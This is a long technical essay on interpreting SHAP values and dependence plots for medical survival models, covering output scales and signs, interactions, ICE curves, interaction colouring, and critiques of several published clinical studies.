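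The sign of a SHAP value can be misleading, as the lymph node plots show. In the Cox model, each cancerous lymph node multiplied the hazard by 1.021, and the women had 1.53 such nodes on average. With that average as the reference, the line crosses zero between one and two nodes, so a woman with one cancerous node gets a slightly negative SHAP value even though each node raises the predicted risk. In the XGBoost model, values were negative for women with no cancerous nodes and positive for women with one or more, which matches how doctors stage the disease.

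For tumour size, the Cox line kept rising while the XGBoost values levelled off near 45 mm. The mean size was 20 mm and the standard deviation 14 mm, so the plateau begins about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. In a cohort this large, many hundreds of women could still be above that size, and other studies cited in the paper support a plateau. But a tree model's output goes flat wherever the model stops splitting, and about 13% of the tumour sizes were missing and were filled in from other covariates. The model also included tumour stage, which partly depends on size, so the size plot doesn't show everything the model learned about size.

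After the benchmark by Dening and colleagues, a reader today would trust the shape of the XGBoost band more than its height, because the researchers had chosen the model's settings by the C-index. The 2021 plots also give each woman a single value for the whole of follow-up. *SurvSHAP(t)*, by Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), introduced a version of SHAP that explains the whole predicted survival curve, so a covariate's SHAP value can change over time. Researchers have since moved on to neural networks. *Interpretable machine learning models to predict survival in esophageal cancer*, by Tuersun, Abudoubari and colleagues (2025), compared seven models, including DeepSurv, on 5,702 patients. The researchers chose to explain a network that predicts survival at many time points at once. With that many outputs, it is no longer obvious which sign is harmful.

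### Which sign is harmful depends on the output

A SHAP value has the same unit as the output it explains, and a positive value always means a higher output. Whether a higher output is worse for the patient depends on what the output is. The table applies to harmful events, such as death.

| Output explained | Unit of the SHAP value | A positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| Log-risk g(x) | Log-hazard, with no time unit | Higher risk |
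| Hazard h(t\|x) | Events per unit of time | Higher risk at time t |
| Cumulative hazard H(t\|x) | None | Higher risk up to time t |
| Probability of the event by time t, 1 − S(t\|x) | Probability | Higher risk up to time t |
| Survival function S(t\|x) | Probability | Better survival to time t |
| Predicted survival time | Months or years | Longer survival |
| Probability of the event in one interval (DeepHit) | Probability | Event more likely in that interval, which can be good or bad |

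Switching from S(t|x) to 1 − S(t|x) changes the sign of every SHAP value but not its size. Other changes of output are nonlinear, so they can create interactions that the log-risk did not have. They also move the point where a plot crosses zero. Suppose that a network uses only age and its log-risk is 0.5A. On the log-risk scale, the age plot crosses zero at A = 0. The hazard is the baseline hazard times exp(0.5A), and the average of exp(0.5A) over the background is 1.13, because the highest-risk patients pull it up. The plot therefore crosses zero at A = 0.25 on the hazard scale, which would be three or four years later in the Dutch cohort. For the same network, a patient with A = 0.1 has a positive SHAP value for log-risk and a negative one for the hazard.

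DeepHit's interval probabilities are harder to interpret. A patient can have a low probability of dying in year 6 because death is likely to come sooner. Krzyziński and colleagues write the event density, the continuous version of DeepHit's output, as the hazard times the probability of surviving to that time. A harmful covariate raises the hazard and lowers the probability of survival. Later in follow-up, the drop in survival can outweigh the rise in hazard, so a harmful covariate can lower the event density.

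For example, a network might have one yes-or-no covariate that is yes for half of the background patients. Those patients have a constant hazard of 0.5 per year, and the others have 0.1 per year.

| Predicted probability | With the covariate | Without it | SHAP value for a patient who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death during year 1 | 39.3% | 9.5% | +14.9 points |
| Death during year 6 | 3.2% | 5.8% | −1.3 points |
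| Death by the end of year 6 | 95.0% | 45.1% | +25.0 points |

A reader who saw only the plot for year 6 would conclude that the covariate protects patients. Adding up the interval probabilities before computing the SHAP values avoids this problem. The sum is the probability of the event by a given time, which goes up whenever the hazard goes up. With competing events, the sum can still be misleading. A covariate that increases deaths from heart disease leaves fewer patients alive to die of cancer, so its SHAP values for cancer death can be negative even if it has no effect on the cancer.

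### Signs and units that published papers confuse

Krzyziński and colleagues defined SurvSHAP(t) for the survival function, so a positive value means the covariate raised the patient's predicted chance of survival. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a rare abdominal cancer in *Explainable machine learning predicts survival of retroperitoneal liposarcoma*, and likewise associated positive values with longer survival. In the heart attack study, Han and colleagues wrote the opposite, that positive values increase the predicted risk of death.

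Both groups used survex, an R package for explaining survival models, and either reading can be correct. According to survex's *Instance Level Parts of Survival Model Predictions*, the relevant function explains the survival function by default. ModelOriented's page on the same function, *predict parts.surv explainer*, lists the cumulative hazard and a risk score as the other choices. Wang and colleagues' reading fits the default. Han and colleagues' reading would fit the cumulative hazard, but their methods section doesn't name the setting, so a reader cannot tell whether the description or the plot is the wrong way round. Readers can usually tell which kind of output was explained from the SHAP values for age. If the oldest patients in a cohort like this have positive values, the output is almost certainly a measure of risk.

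Readers also can't tell which sign is harmful from the method's name alone. Tuersun and colleagues state that SurvSHAP(t) decomposes the cumulative hazard, and they read positive values as higher mortality. That reading is consistent with their definition, but their definition differs from the original one.

The harmful sign can change between figures in the same paper. Wang and colleagues follow their SurvSHAP(t) plot with one from SurvLIME, a method that approximates the model near one patient with a small Cox model. SurvLIME's values describe effects on the hazard, so higher values in that plot mean lower chances of survival.

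The event in a survival model is sometimes a good outcome. In *Risk factors for prolonged respiratory support in late preterm infants*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2026) modelled the time until 365 babies came off breathing support, with successful weaning as the event. A higher hazard therefore means earlier weaning, and a positive SHAP value on the log-hazard scale is good for the baby. However, they interpret positive values as prolonged dependence on oxygen. They treat a high level of the enzyme superoxide dismutase as a warning sign, although its hazard ratio of 1.014 per unit means slightly earlier weaning. They also conclude that a breathing mask called NCPAP can shorten support, but its hazard ratio of 0.703 means that babies on the mask came off support more slowly, possibly because doctors gave it to the sicker ones.

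The same study reports from its dependence plot that the enzyme's contribution grows faster above 160 units per millilitre, and suggests this level as a reference for treatment thresholds. But the SHAP values explain a linear Cox score, in which each additional unit changes the score by the same amount at every level. The median enzyme level was 154, so 160 is just above the point where a straight line would cross zero. The reported threshold is probably this zero crossing again, with some sampling noise from the estimator.

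Errors in units are harder to notice. SHAP's *NHANES I Survival Model*, a widely copied example in the library's documentation, trains XGBoost with a Cox loss on an American health survey that tracked deaths among its participants. The page describes the model's output as the "change in log odds of dying", but the output is actually a log-hazard, the same quantity as a DeepSurv log-risk. Log-odds are the right unit for a classifier, such as the model on the library's scatter plot page that predicts who earns more than $50,000.

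Reading a change in log-risk as a change in log-odds makes little difference when the event is rare. If a patient has a 1% chance of dying within five years and the log-risk rises by 0.69, the hazard doubles and the chance becomes 1.99%. Doubling the odds would give 1.98%. If the starting chance is 50%, however, doubling the hazard gives 75% and doubling the odds gives 67%. Treating SHAP values as log-odds would therefore give the wrong probabilities in a cohort where death is common, such as cancer patients.

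### How coding changes the picture

The survey's sex covariate, sex_isFemale, codes women as 1 and men as 0. Its dependence plot has two columns of dots, and the column at 0 is higher because the model links being a man to a higher risk of death. A reader who assumed that 1 meant male would reverse the finding. Recoding men as 1 would swap the columns, but every patient would keep the same SHAP value as long as the model's predictions and the background patients stayed the same. The library can print "male" and "female" on the axis instead of the codes, which prevents that misreading.

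The two columns are rarely the same distance from zero. Suppose men's log-risk is 0.4 higher than women's, without interactions, and 30% of the background patients are women. Each man then has a SHAP value of 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.12 and each woman has −0.7 × 0.4 = −0.28. The gap between the columns is the 0.4 difference between the sexes, but the height of each column also depends on how common each group is in the background. If 1% of background patients carry a mutation with the same effect of 0.4, carriers get about +0.40 and everyone else gets −0.004. Non-carriers get a value near zero only because nearly all the background patients are non-carriers too.

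When numeric codes stand for categories with no natural order, such as types of tumour, the order of the columns is arbitrary. A line drawn through the columns has no meaning, and only their heights can be compared.

On some medical scales, lower values are worse. High blood creatinine is a sign of poor kidney function, but a high eGFR, the filtration rate doctors calculate from creatinine, is a sign of good function. A model could use either measure, and its predicted log-risk would normally rise with creatinine and fall with eGFR, because both patterns reflect the same harm from failing kidneys. In Han and colleagues' heart attack model, which used eGFR, higher values lowered the predicted risk.

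When inputs are standardised, the horizontal axis is in standard deviations. In the running example, age has a slope of 0.5 per standard deviation for a patient with an average biomarker. If the standard deviation is 14 years, as in the Dutch cohort, that is about 0.036 per year. Converting the axis labels back to years doesn't change the heights of the points, and it makes the plot much easier to check against clinical knowledge. Logarithms also change the axis. One of Han and colleagues' covariates is the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of two blood fats, so a step of 1 along its axis is a tenfold change in the ratio.

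The output can also be standardised. For their ordinary SHAP plots, Han and colleagues explained a standardised risk score, averaged over 20 versions of the data with the missing values filled in differently. A value of 0.3 on such a plot is a shift of 0.3 in that score, whose units depend on how widely risk varies in the cohort. Rescaling preserves the signs and the ranking of the covariates, but the heights are no longer on the log-hazard scale and cannot be compared with those from another study.

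## Does the plot show how predicted risk changes when one covariate changes?

The model effect of age is the change in predicted risk when a patient's age changes and every other input stays fixed. A dependence plot shows this effect exactly when the network's log-risk contains no interactions. With interactions, the plotted slope is usually wrong and can have the wrong sign, so rising points on an age plot don't necessarily mean that the network would predict a higher risk for the same patient at an older age.

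### When the log-risk is additive

A log-risk is additive if it is a sum of separate curves, one for each covariate:

g(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

The curves can have any shape. In marginal SHAP, each known covariate adds the height of its own curve at the patient's value, and each absent covariate adds the average height of its curve over the background data. When covariate i becomes known, gᵢ(xᵢ) takes the place of E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)] and no other term changes. The change is the same for every coalition, so it is also the weighted average:

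φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)]

The dependence plot is therefore the covariate's own curve, shifted to average zero over the background data. The shift does not change the differences between points on the curve. For the U-shaped score 0.5A², moving from A = 1 to A = 2 raises the SHAP value from 0 to 1.5, and any patient's log-risk also rises by 1.5.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that marginal SHAP values follow an additive model's curve for each covariate, up to a constant, even if the covariates are strongly correlated. This is because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the terms are correlated. Conditional SHAP has the same property only for independent covariates. They also ran KernelSHAP on an additive model trained on survey data, and the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

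### Where the rest of an interaction goes

The running example has an interaction, g = 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.4AB, and SHAP gives half of the joint term to each covariate. If age rises by one unit, the log-risk changes by 0.5 + 0.4B, but age's SHAP value changes by only 0.5 + 0.2B. The other 0.2B goes to the biomarker's SHAP value, although the biomarker has not changed. For a patient with B = −1.5, a one-unit rise in age therefore lowers the log-risk by 0.1 but raises age's SHAP value by 0.2.

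| | A = 1 | A = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of age | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| SHAP value of the biomarker | −0.75 | −1.05 | −0.30 |
| Predicted log-risk | −0.55 | −0.65 | −0.10 |

Age's SHAP value doubles, so someone who takes the age plot to show how predicted risk changes with age would expect this patient's hazard to rise by about 22%. The network instead predicts a fall of about 10%.

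The plotted slope and the model's slope have opposite signs when the biomarker is between −2.5 and −1.25, which would be true of about 10% of patients if the biomarker is normally distributed. At −2.5, age's SHAP value is zero at every age, but each standard deviation increase in age lowers the log-risk by 0.5. For most other patients, the plotted slope has the right sign but the wrong size. For example, when the biomarker is 1.5, the plotted slope is 0.8 and the model's slope is 1.1.

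Each dependence plot shows only part of every joint term, so it understates interactions. A subgroup whose predicted risk responds unusually to age will therefore look more like everyone else than it should.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much broader negative result about a user who sees one patient's SHAP values and wants to know whether raising a covariate would raise the prediction. If the model could be any function that a reasonably large neural network can represent, the user cannot in general do better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, and a trained network may be far from the worst case. The result also concerns a single patient's SHAP values, whereas a dependence plot shows values from many patients.

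Seeing many patients can help. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a one-input model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. The prediction peaks at x = 1, where the SHAP value is +2. Someone who saw only that value might wrongly expect a larger x to raise the prediction further. A dependence plot would prevent this mistake by showing the peak. It cannot do so in the running example, because the points to the right of a patient belong to other people with different biomarker values.

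### Partial dependence and individual curves

A more direct way to find a model effect is to change the input and rerun the network. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve does this for one patient. The software keeps the patient's other covariates as recorded, runs the network at a series of ages and joins up the predictions. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced these curves to improve on the partial dependence plot, an older method that averages the predictions over all patients at each age. The partial dependence curve is the average of the individual curves. In the running example,

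individual curve at age a: 0.3B + (0.5 + 0.4B)a

partial dependence at age a: 0.5a

The three methods give different slopes for age:

| Biomarker | Partial dependence | SHAP dependence plot | Individual curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Only the individual curve shows how each patient's predicted risk changes with age. The SHAP slope is halfway between the other two slopes because SHAP averages age's contribution when it is added alone and when it is added after the biomarker. For the patient with A = 1 and B = −1.5, these contributions were +0.50 and −0.10.

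*How do features act in an individual prediction* (Oh, 2026) proposes reporting both numbers along with a label. This patient's age would be labelled "reversed", because the other covariates reverse the direction of its effect. On eight real data sets, 45–57% of the pairs of covariates with nearly equal SHAP values received different labels. The exact share would vary with the threshold the labels use for the smallest effect worth noticing, but points at the same height can clearly represent different behaviour.

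Partial dependence can describe the whole cohort, for example by showing that one more standard deviation of age raises the average log-risk by 0.5. However, the single line does not show whether some patients' predictions fall. Goldstein and colleagues simulated an extreme case, in which the outcome rose by 5 per unit of one covariate for half of the records and fell by 5 per unit for the rest. The fitted model's partial dependence line was nearly flat, while the individual curves formed a cross. The exact SHAP values for the simulated function would also form a cross, but with slopes of 2.5 and −2.5.

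*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) suggests splitting the data into regions where the individual curves have similar shapes and averaging within each region. If the biomarker in the running example is normally distributed, patients with values below −1.25 would get their own line, which would fall by about 0.2 per standard deviation of age.

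SHAP values are measured relative to the average prediction, while an individual curve shows how one patient's predicted risk changes with a covariate. A patient of average age with B = 2 has a SHAP value of 0 for age, but their individual curve has a slope of 1.3, so their predicted risk would climb steeply if the age input rose. Both numbers are correct because they measure different things.

Individual curves start at different heights, which can make differences in slope hard to see, so analysts often subtract each curve's value at a reference age. If the model is additive, the centred curves coincide. Herbinger and colleagues point out that the curves do not show which other covariate is responsible for a difference in slope. Interaction colouring on SHAP plots is meant to identify that covariate. A curve can also include ages that are implausible given the patient's other covariate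 values. For models that predict a survival curve, Langbein and colleagues define a version in which each patient has a prediction for every combination of covariate value and time.

### Adding bounds to the plot

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) applies the same argument to a doctor checking a heart disease model. The SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor might conclude that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.

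To show how this can fail, the researchers trained 100 small decision trees on a public heart disease data set and plotted the age values of one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The points appeared to rise with age. When the researchers varied that patient's age in the model and held the other inputs fixed, the prediction fell as age rose.

They explain that the prediction is the sum of the base value and all the SHAP values, while the age plot shows only the SHAP value for age. The others can change when age changes. Among the similar patients who had chest pain during exercise, the SHAP value for that symptom ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so other covariates must influence it. That range does not prove that age is one of them. The falling prediction is stronger evidence because it comes directly from the model.

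They propose an "explanation card", a plot with added information about how far a reader can trust it. For SHAP, the main addition is a pair of dotted lines:

1. Find the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and the range of ages they cover.
2. Compute each neighbour's individual curve over that range.
3. Shift each curve up or down until it passes through that neighbour's own point on the dependence plot.
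4. At each age, draw the highest and the lowest of the shifted curves as dotted lines.

If the dotted lines are close together, the plotted trend is a fair guide to how the prediction changes for these patients. In the running example, neighbours with ages from A = 1 to A = 2 and biomarker values from −1.5 to −0.5 have SHAP values between 0.2 and 0.4 at A = 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 at A = 2, which looks like a clear rise. Between those ages, the upper dotted line would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, but the lower one would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, so the prediction may fall for some of these patients.

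The heart disease model had a narrow band around one patient and a wide band around another, so a reassuring card for one patient does not mean the whole model can be trusted. The band also covers only the neighbours used to draw it. A wide band shows that the plot is a poor guide, but the card does not include a better one. The researchers have not yet tested whether doctors make fewer mistakes with the cards.

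Günther and colleagues also use vertical spread to bound how far a model is from additive. If, for every covariate, the SHAP values of patients who share its value have an average variance of at most ε, then an additive model can reproduce the predictions with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of covariates. In the running example, the variance is 0.04 for both covariates, so the bound is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. The actual error from leaving out the interaction is also 0.16, a root mean squared error of 0.4 on the log-risk scale. With 20 covariates the multiplier is 400, so the bound is useful only if the spread is very small.

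### Dividing a prediction or forecasting a change

SHAP's defenders can reply that it was never meant to forecast a change. Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as decomposing a single prediction, and how the prediction would respond to an intervention is a separate question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* criticizes the method but describes SHAP values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?"

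For the patient with A = 1 and B = −1.5, the SHAP values are a correct answer to that question, but they don't guarantee that a higher age would raise the total. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) similarly describes SHAP values as contrasts with the background data, with no obvious interpretation as advice on what to change.

The defence is sound for the SHAP values themselves, but it does not justify the usual reading of the plot. The SHAP documentation encourages that reading by saying the plot shows "the effect a single feature has on the predictions". It describes the vertical axis more accurately, defining the SHAP value as how much knowing the covariate's value changes the output. Under that definition, an analyst can write that age contributes more to the predicted risk of older patients, but needs evidence from an additive model or from individual curves to write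 that a patient's predicted risk rises with age.

Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that running a model repeatedly on changed inputs is the reliable way to learn how it responds. This takes little computation: individual curves for 500 patients at 50 ages each need 25,000 network runs, an eighth of what KernelSHAP needs by default to explain one patient with 100 background records. The curves show how the prediction responds to a change in the network's input, not what would happen if the patient changed.

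## What does the interaction colouring show?

Interaction colouring colours each point on a dependence plot by the value of a second covariate, usually blue for low and red for high. If the two covariates interact in the network, the red points at a given value of the first covariate should lie mostly above the blue ones, or mostly below them. Software normally picks the second covariate with a quick ranking that does not test whether an interaction exists, so the colours can only suggest one. SHAP interaction values take longer to compute but can confirm it.

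### Why interactions spread the points

In the running example, the marginal SHAP value of age is 0.5A + 0.2AB, so patients of the same age have different values if their biomarkers differ.

| Age | SHAP value of age if B = −1 (blue) | SHAP value of age if B = 1 (red) | Colour on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = −1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | Blue |
| A = 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| A = 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Red |
| A = 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Red |

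The points form a bow tie with its knot at the average age, A = 0, where the colours swap sides. This pattern shows that predicted risk rises more steeply with age, at every age, when the biomarker is high. In this network, the biomarker's effect on risk reverses at A = −0.75, where its slope, 0.3 + 0.4A, is zero, and not at the knot. The knot is at A = 0 only because that is the average age of the background patients. If their average age were one standard deviation higher, the knot would move to A = 1.

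*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains the spread in general terms, using the functional ANOVA decomposition of a model into single-covariate curves and joint terms. Age's SHAP value is its own curve plus its shares of the joint terms that involve age. The curve has the same height for all patients of the same age, so with exact marginal SHAP values any vertical spread must come from the joint terms. (Conditional SHAP can produce spread without any interaction when covariates are correlated.)

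KernelSHAP's random errors also spread the points, but with red and blue mixed. Spread with no colour pattern can therefore mean that the estimator is noisy, the colours show the wrong covariate, or several interactions overlap.

The colouring points to an interaction only if the colour changes from bottom to top among patients of about the same age. A change from left to right shows a correlation between the two covariates. For example, if blood pressure tends to rise with age, an age plot coloured by blood pressure goes from blue on the left to red on the right, even if the network is additive.

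### How software chooses the colour

The source code of an R plotting package, shapviz's *R/potential_interactions.R*, sets out the ranking in full:

1. Sort the patients into bins by the plotted covariate. The default number of bins is the smaller of √n and n/20, rounded up, so 500 patients give 23 bins of about 22 each.
2. In each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the SHAP values from a candidate covariate, and record R², the share of their variance that the line explains.
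3. Average R² over the bins, giving bins with more patients more weight.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, and colour the plot by the one with the highest average.

The package's help text incorrectly describes step 2 as a regression on the plotted covariate; the code regresses on the candidate. The bins are necessary because age's SHAP value depends mostly on age. Without them, any covariate that rises with age would appear to explain that value.

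With 500 patients from the running example and normally distributed covariates, the biomarker's R² is about 0.98 in the bin around A = 1. In the middle bin it is close to zero, because the interaction produces almost no spread there and the SHAP values differ mainly because of small differences in age. The average over all 23 bins is about 0.87, so the biomarker would easily score higher than an unrelated covariate.

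The SHAP Python library has its own version, a function it uses whenever the analyst asks for an automatic colour. According to the documentation, which gives less detail, the function "just bins the SHAP values for a feature along that feature's value", and true interaction values should come from XGBoost. An example there uses the function "to guess which features may interact with age" and then draws a plot for each of the top three candidates. This is better than relying on a single plot, since a covariate can interact with several others.

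Any such ranking has a top candidate, even if the network is additive and its SHAP values spread only because of estimation error. In a bin of 22 patients, a covariate unrelated to the SHAP values has an R² of about 0.05 by chance, and the best of thirty will average somewhat more. shapviz can correct for this with adjusted R², but the option is off by default.

Proxies are a more serious problem. Suppose the data also contain a second blood test that the network does not use but that has a correlation of 0.9 with the biomarker. In a narrow bin around A = 1, the biomarker explains all of the spread and the second test explains 0.9², or 81%. An analyst who colours the plot by the second test will see red points above blue ones and may report an interaction that is not in the model. The biomarker would usually rank higher, but not always. If the network uses only whether the biomarker is above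 its average, a straight line in the biomarker explains just 64% of the spread, and a good proxy for being above average can rank above it. If a candidate feature's own SHAP values are zero for every patient, the network almost certainly doesn't use it.

Fitting a straight line causes other errors. If the joint term were 0.4A(B² − 1), so that both high and low biomarker values made age matter more, the average R² of a normally distributed biomarker would be near zero and the software would probably colour by another feature. For categorical features such as tumour type, shapviz converts the labels to numbers by default, so the result depends on an arbitrary order.

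R² also doesn't reflect the size of the spread. A covariate that explains a tiny spread among young patients gets the same score as one that explains a large spread among old patients, if both fit equally well in the same number of bins. shapviz has a setting that gives more weight to bins with more spread, but it is also off by default.

### Interaction values

An interaction value is the part of a prediction that SHAP assigns to two covariates jointly. For covariates i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the joint contribution is

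δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

δ(S) is what the two features together add to a coalition S, beyond the sum of what each adds separately. The interaction value is a weighted average of δ(S) over all coalitions that exclude both features, with weight |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!. In the running example the only such coalition is the empty one, so the interaction value is g − 0.5A − 0.3B + 0, or 0.4AB.

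Software stores the results for each patient in a matrix. Each off-diagonal cell holds half of an interaction value, because every pair appears twice, and each diagonal cell holds what remains of a covariate's SHAP value, called its main effect. For the patient with A = 1 and B = −1.5, the interaction value is −0.60 and the matrix is:

| | Age | Biomarker | Row sum (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|
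| Age | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Biomarker | −0.30 | −0.45 | −0.75 |

The four cells add up to −0.55, the patient's log-risk. The Python library doubles the off-diagonal cells before plotting, and so does the R package, as shapviz's *SHAP Dependence Plot* page explains. An analyst who exports the matrix and plots it with other software must double these cells first, or every interaction will look half as strong as it is.

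The matrix gives two plots instead of one. The main-effect plot for age is the line 0.5A with no vertical spread, and the interaction plot is a fan of points at 0.4AB. Their slopes add up to the model's effect of age, 0.5 + 0.4B, which includes the half of the interaction that the ordinary dependence plot leaves out. For the patient with B = −1.5, the slopes are 0.5 and −0.6, so their sum is −0.1 and predicted risk falls with age. With more covariates, the analyst has to add age's interaction with each of them.

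This works exactly only if the network has no interactions among three or more covariates. Suppose a joint term of three independent covariates, which averages to zero over each of them, adds 0.6 to a patient's log-risk. Interaction values assign 0.3 to each of the three pairs, or 0.9 in total, so each main effect gets −0.1 to bring the sum back to 0.6. Because the term varies between patients, the main-effect plots will also have some spread.

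Another definition, the Shapley–Taylor index, would assign 0.2 to each pair and nothing to the main effects. According to the abstract of *SHAP-IQ*, three definitions of Shapley interactions with different axioms have been proposed, and the choice of a unique one is an open question. A report of interaction values should therefore name the definition used.

### A sex gap that peaks at 60

In the documentation for SHAP's NHANES survival model, the software automatically coloured the age plot by systolic blood pressure. The code comments describe this as a potential interaction that still needs checking. The page then computes the interaction matrix for 300 people. The resulting main-effect plot for age has no vertical spread, so any three-way interactions involving age are probably small, even though the model's trees are three levels deep and could represent them.

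One interaction plot has age on the horizontal axis and the age–sex interaction value on the vertical axis, with men and women in different colours. SHAP concludes from this plot that the gap in death risk between the sexes varies with age and peaks at 60. The distance between the colours is only the part of the gap that changes with age. The constant part is in the main effect of sex, so a reader needs both parts to work out how large the gap is at 60.

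The gap is also a difference in log-hazard, so it measures a ratio of death rates. Suppose women's hazard is 1% a year at 60 and 4% at 75, and men's is twice as high at 60 but 1.5 times as high at 75. The ratio falls with age, but the absolute difference doubles from one percentage point a year to two. A doctor who wants to know at what age sex makes the most difference to the number of deaths would need the absolute hazards.

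Someone who looked only at the automatic plot would have missed this interaction, because the software coloured the age plot by blood pressure. The page also sums the absolute interaction values over the 300 people and draws the 12 covariates with the largest totals as a grid. The grid shows how strongly each pair interacts, but not in which direction. All of these plots describe the fitted model, and the page warns that its patterns are a proof of concept and not medical advice.

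### Interaction values for a neural network

XGBoost computes exact interaction values quickly by using the structure of decision trees, a shortcut that isn't available for neural networks. If an analyst has already run the network on every coalition, the interaction values require no further runs, since δ(S) is calculated from the same values v(S). Running the network on every coalition is feasible for about ten covariates. With ten, the runs that give a patient's exact SHAP values also give all 45 interaction values.

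With more covariates, the values have to be estimated from a sample of coalitions. KernelSHAP-IQ extends the KernelSHAP regression by fitting a number for each pair as well as each covariate, while SHAP-IQ averages sampled coalition values directly. Twenty covariates form 190 pairs, so the regression has to estimate 210 numbers instead of 20 and needs many more coalitions for the same accuracy. The Python package shapiq includes such estimators, and a worked example in its documentation uses 200 coalitions for each of 200 records. That keeps the example fast, but 200 coalitions are too few to fit 210 numbers.

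The dependence plot in shapiq can show an interaction value on the vertical axis and either of the two interacting covariates on the horizontal axis. The points are uncoloured unless the user names a covariate, so readers can't mistake a default colour for a finding. SurvSHAP-IQ computes interaction values for whole survival curves.

### A breast cancer network

Published studies often rely on the colours alone. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to predict whether breast cancer would spread to other organs within 5, 10 or 15 years of treatment, and used KernelSHAP to explain the best network for each period. In the 15-year network, age was the most important covariate, grouped as under 50, 50 to 69, and 70 or over. They coloured the dependence plot for age by whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes, the covariate most strongly associated with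 its SHAP values.

At the same age, SHAP values differed between women with and without affected nodes, and the researchers concluded that the two covariates "indeed interact" in the prediction. Women with affected nodes tended to have higher SHAP values than women without them in the younger groups, and lower values in the older groups. The plot has the same bow-tie shape as the running example, but with the colours swapped. The network's predicted risk rises less with age when the nodes are affected.

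The plot supports that much if the estimates are accurate, but the interaction may come only from the scale of the output. The networks were classifiers, whose predicted probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Suppose that a younger woman with clear nodes has a 50% risk of spread, and that older age and affected nodes each multiply the odds by 4, with no interaction on the log-odds scale. Either factor alone raises the risk by 30 percentage points, to 80%, but adding the second raises it by only 14 more, to about 94%.

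| | Younger | Older | Rise with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear nodes | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Affected nodes | 80% | 94% | 14 points |

If each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the background, the SHAP values of age are −13 and +13 points for women with clear nodes and −9 and +9 for women with affected nodes. The plot shows the same bow tie Jiang and colleagues describe. In their 15-year data, 81% of women had metastases, so many predictions were probably close enough to the ceiling to produce this pattern. Running SHAP on the log-odds would show whether any interaction remains.

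The study's way of choosing the colour is also a concern. It describes ranking covariates by the strength of their association with age's SHAP values, without mentioning bins. If that association was a correlation over all patients, the ranking could easily miss an interaction. In the running example, the biomarker's correlation with age's SHAP values is positive among older patients and negative among younger ones. These cancel to zero overall, so a covariate that merely rises with age would rank higher.

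The background data were cluster averages, 17 of them if the rule of one per covariate applied to the 15-year model. Averaging women with and without affected nodes gives a lymph node status between 0 and 1, which no patient has, so the network's predictions for these averages may be unreliable.

The larger problem is censoring. The study describes no method for handling women whose follow-up ended early, and its case counts suggest that it left them out.

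| Period | Women in the data | Women with metastases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4,189 | 437 | 10% |
| 10 years | 1,827 | 572 | 31% |
| 15 years | 751 | 608 | 81% |

Between the 5-year and the 15-year data, the number of women without metastases falls from 3,752 to 143. A woman whose cancer spread in year 3 counts as a case in all three data sets, but a woman last seen healthy in year 9 has no known status at 15 years and apparently drops out of the last two data sets. The 81% and the base value to which the SHAP values are added are therefore mostly a result of who remained in the data.

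Dropping these women could also create the effect of age. Suppose 200 of 1,000 younger women and 200 of 1,000 older women develop metastases within 15 years, so age has no effect. Of the 800 women in each group without metastases, 240 of the younger and 80 of the older are still under observation after 15 years, because more of the older women have died of other causes. Among the women left in the data, 45% of the younger (200 of 440) and 71% of the older (200 of 280) have metastases. A network trained on these data would learn that age raises the risk considerably.

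Jiang and colleagues mention deaths from other causes among older women when discussing why age matters. Age was not among the top three covariates for the 5-year networks, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. A survival network would have kept every woman in the data up to her last visit, although it would still have needed to treat deaths from other causes as a competing event.

### A lung transplantation network

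In *Early identification of high-risk individuals for mortality after lung transplantation*, Tran-Dinh, Atchade and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict death within one year of a transplant. The data covered 252 patients at a Paris hospital, 63 of whom died. For each covariate they examined, they ranked the others by estimated interaction strength and coloured the dependence plot by the top three. They report that acute kidney failure has "major interactions" with its three selected covariates. But a ranking yields a top three for any network, so the selection is not evidence of an interaction.

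The plot for the length of stay in intensive care was L-shaped, and its colours were "all over the place". The researchers took the scattered colours to indicate complex interactions and the L-shape to indicate a threshold in the interacting covariate. Neither conclusion follows from the plot. Scattered colours mean that the chosen covariate does not explain the spread, which could equally come from an interaction with something else or from estimation error. The horizontal axis is the length of stay, so a bend in the cloud of points is a bend in the effect of the stay, not a threshold in the covariate shown by the colours.

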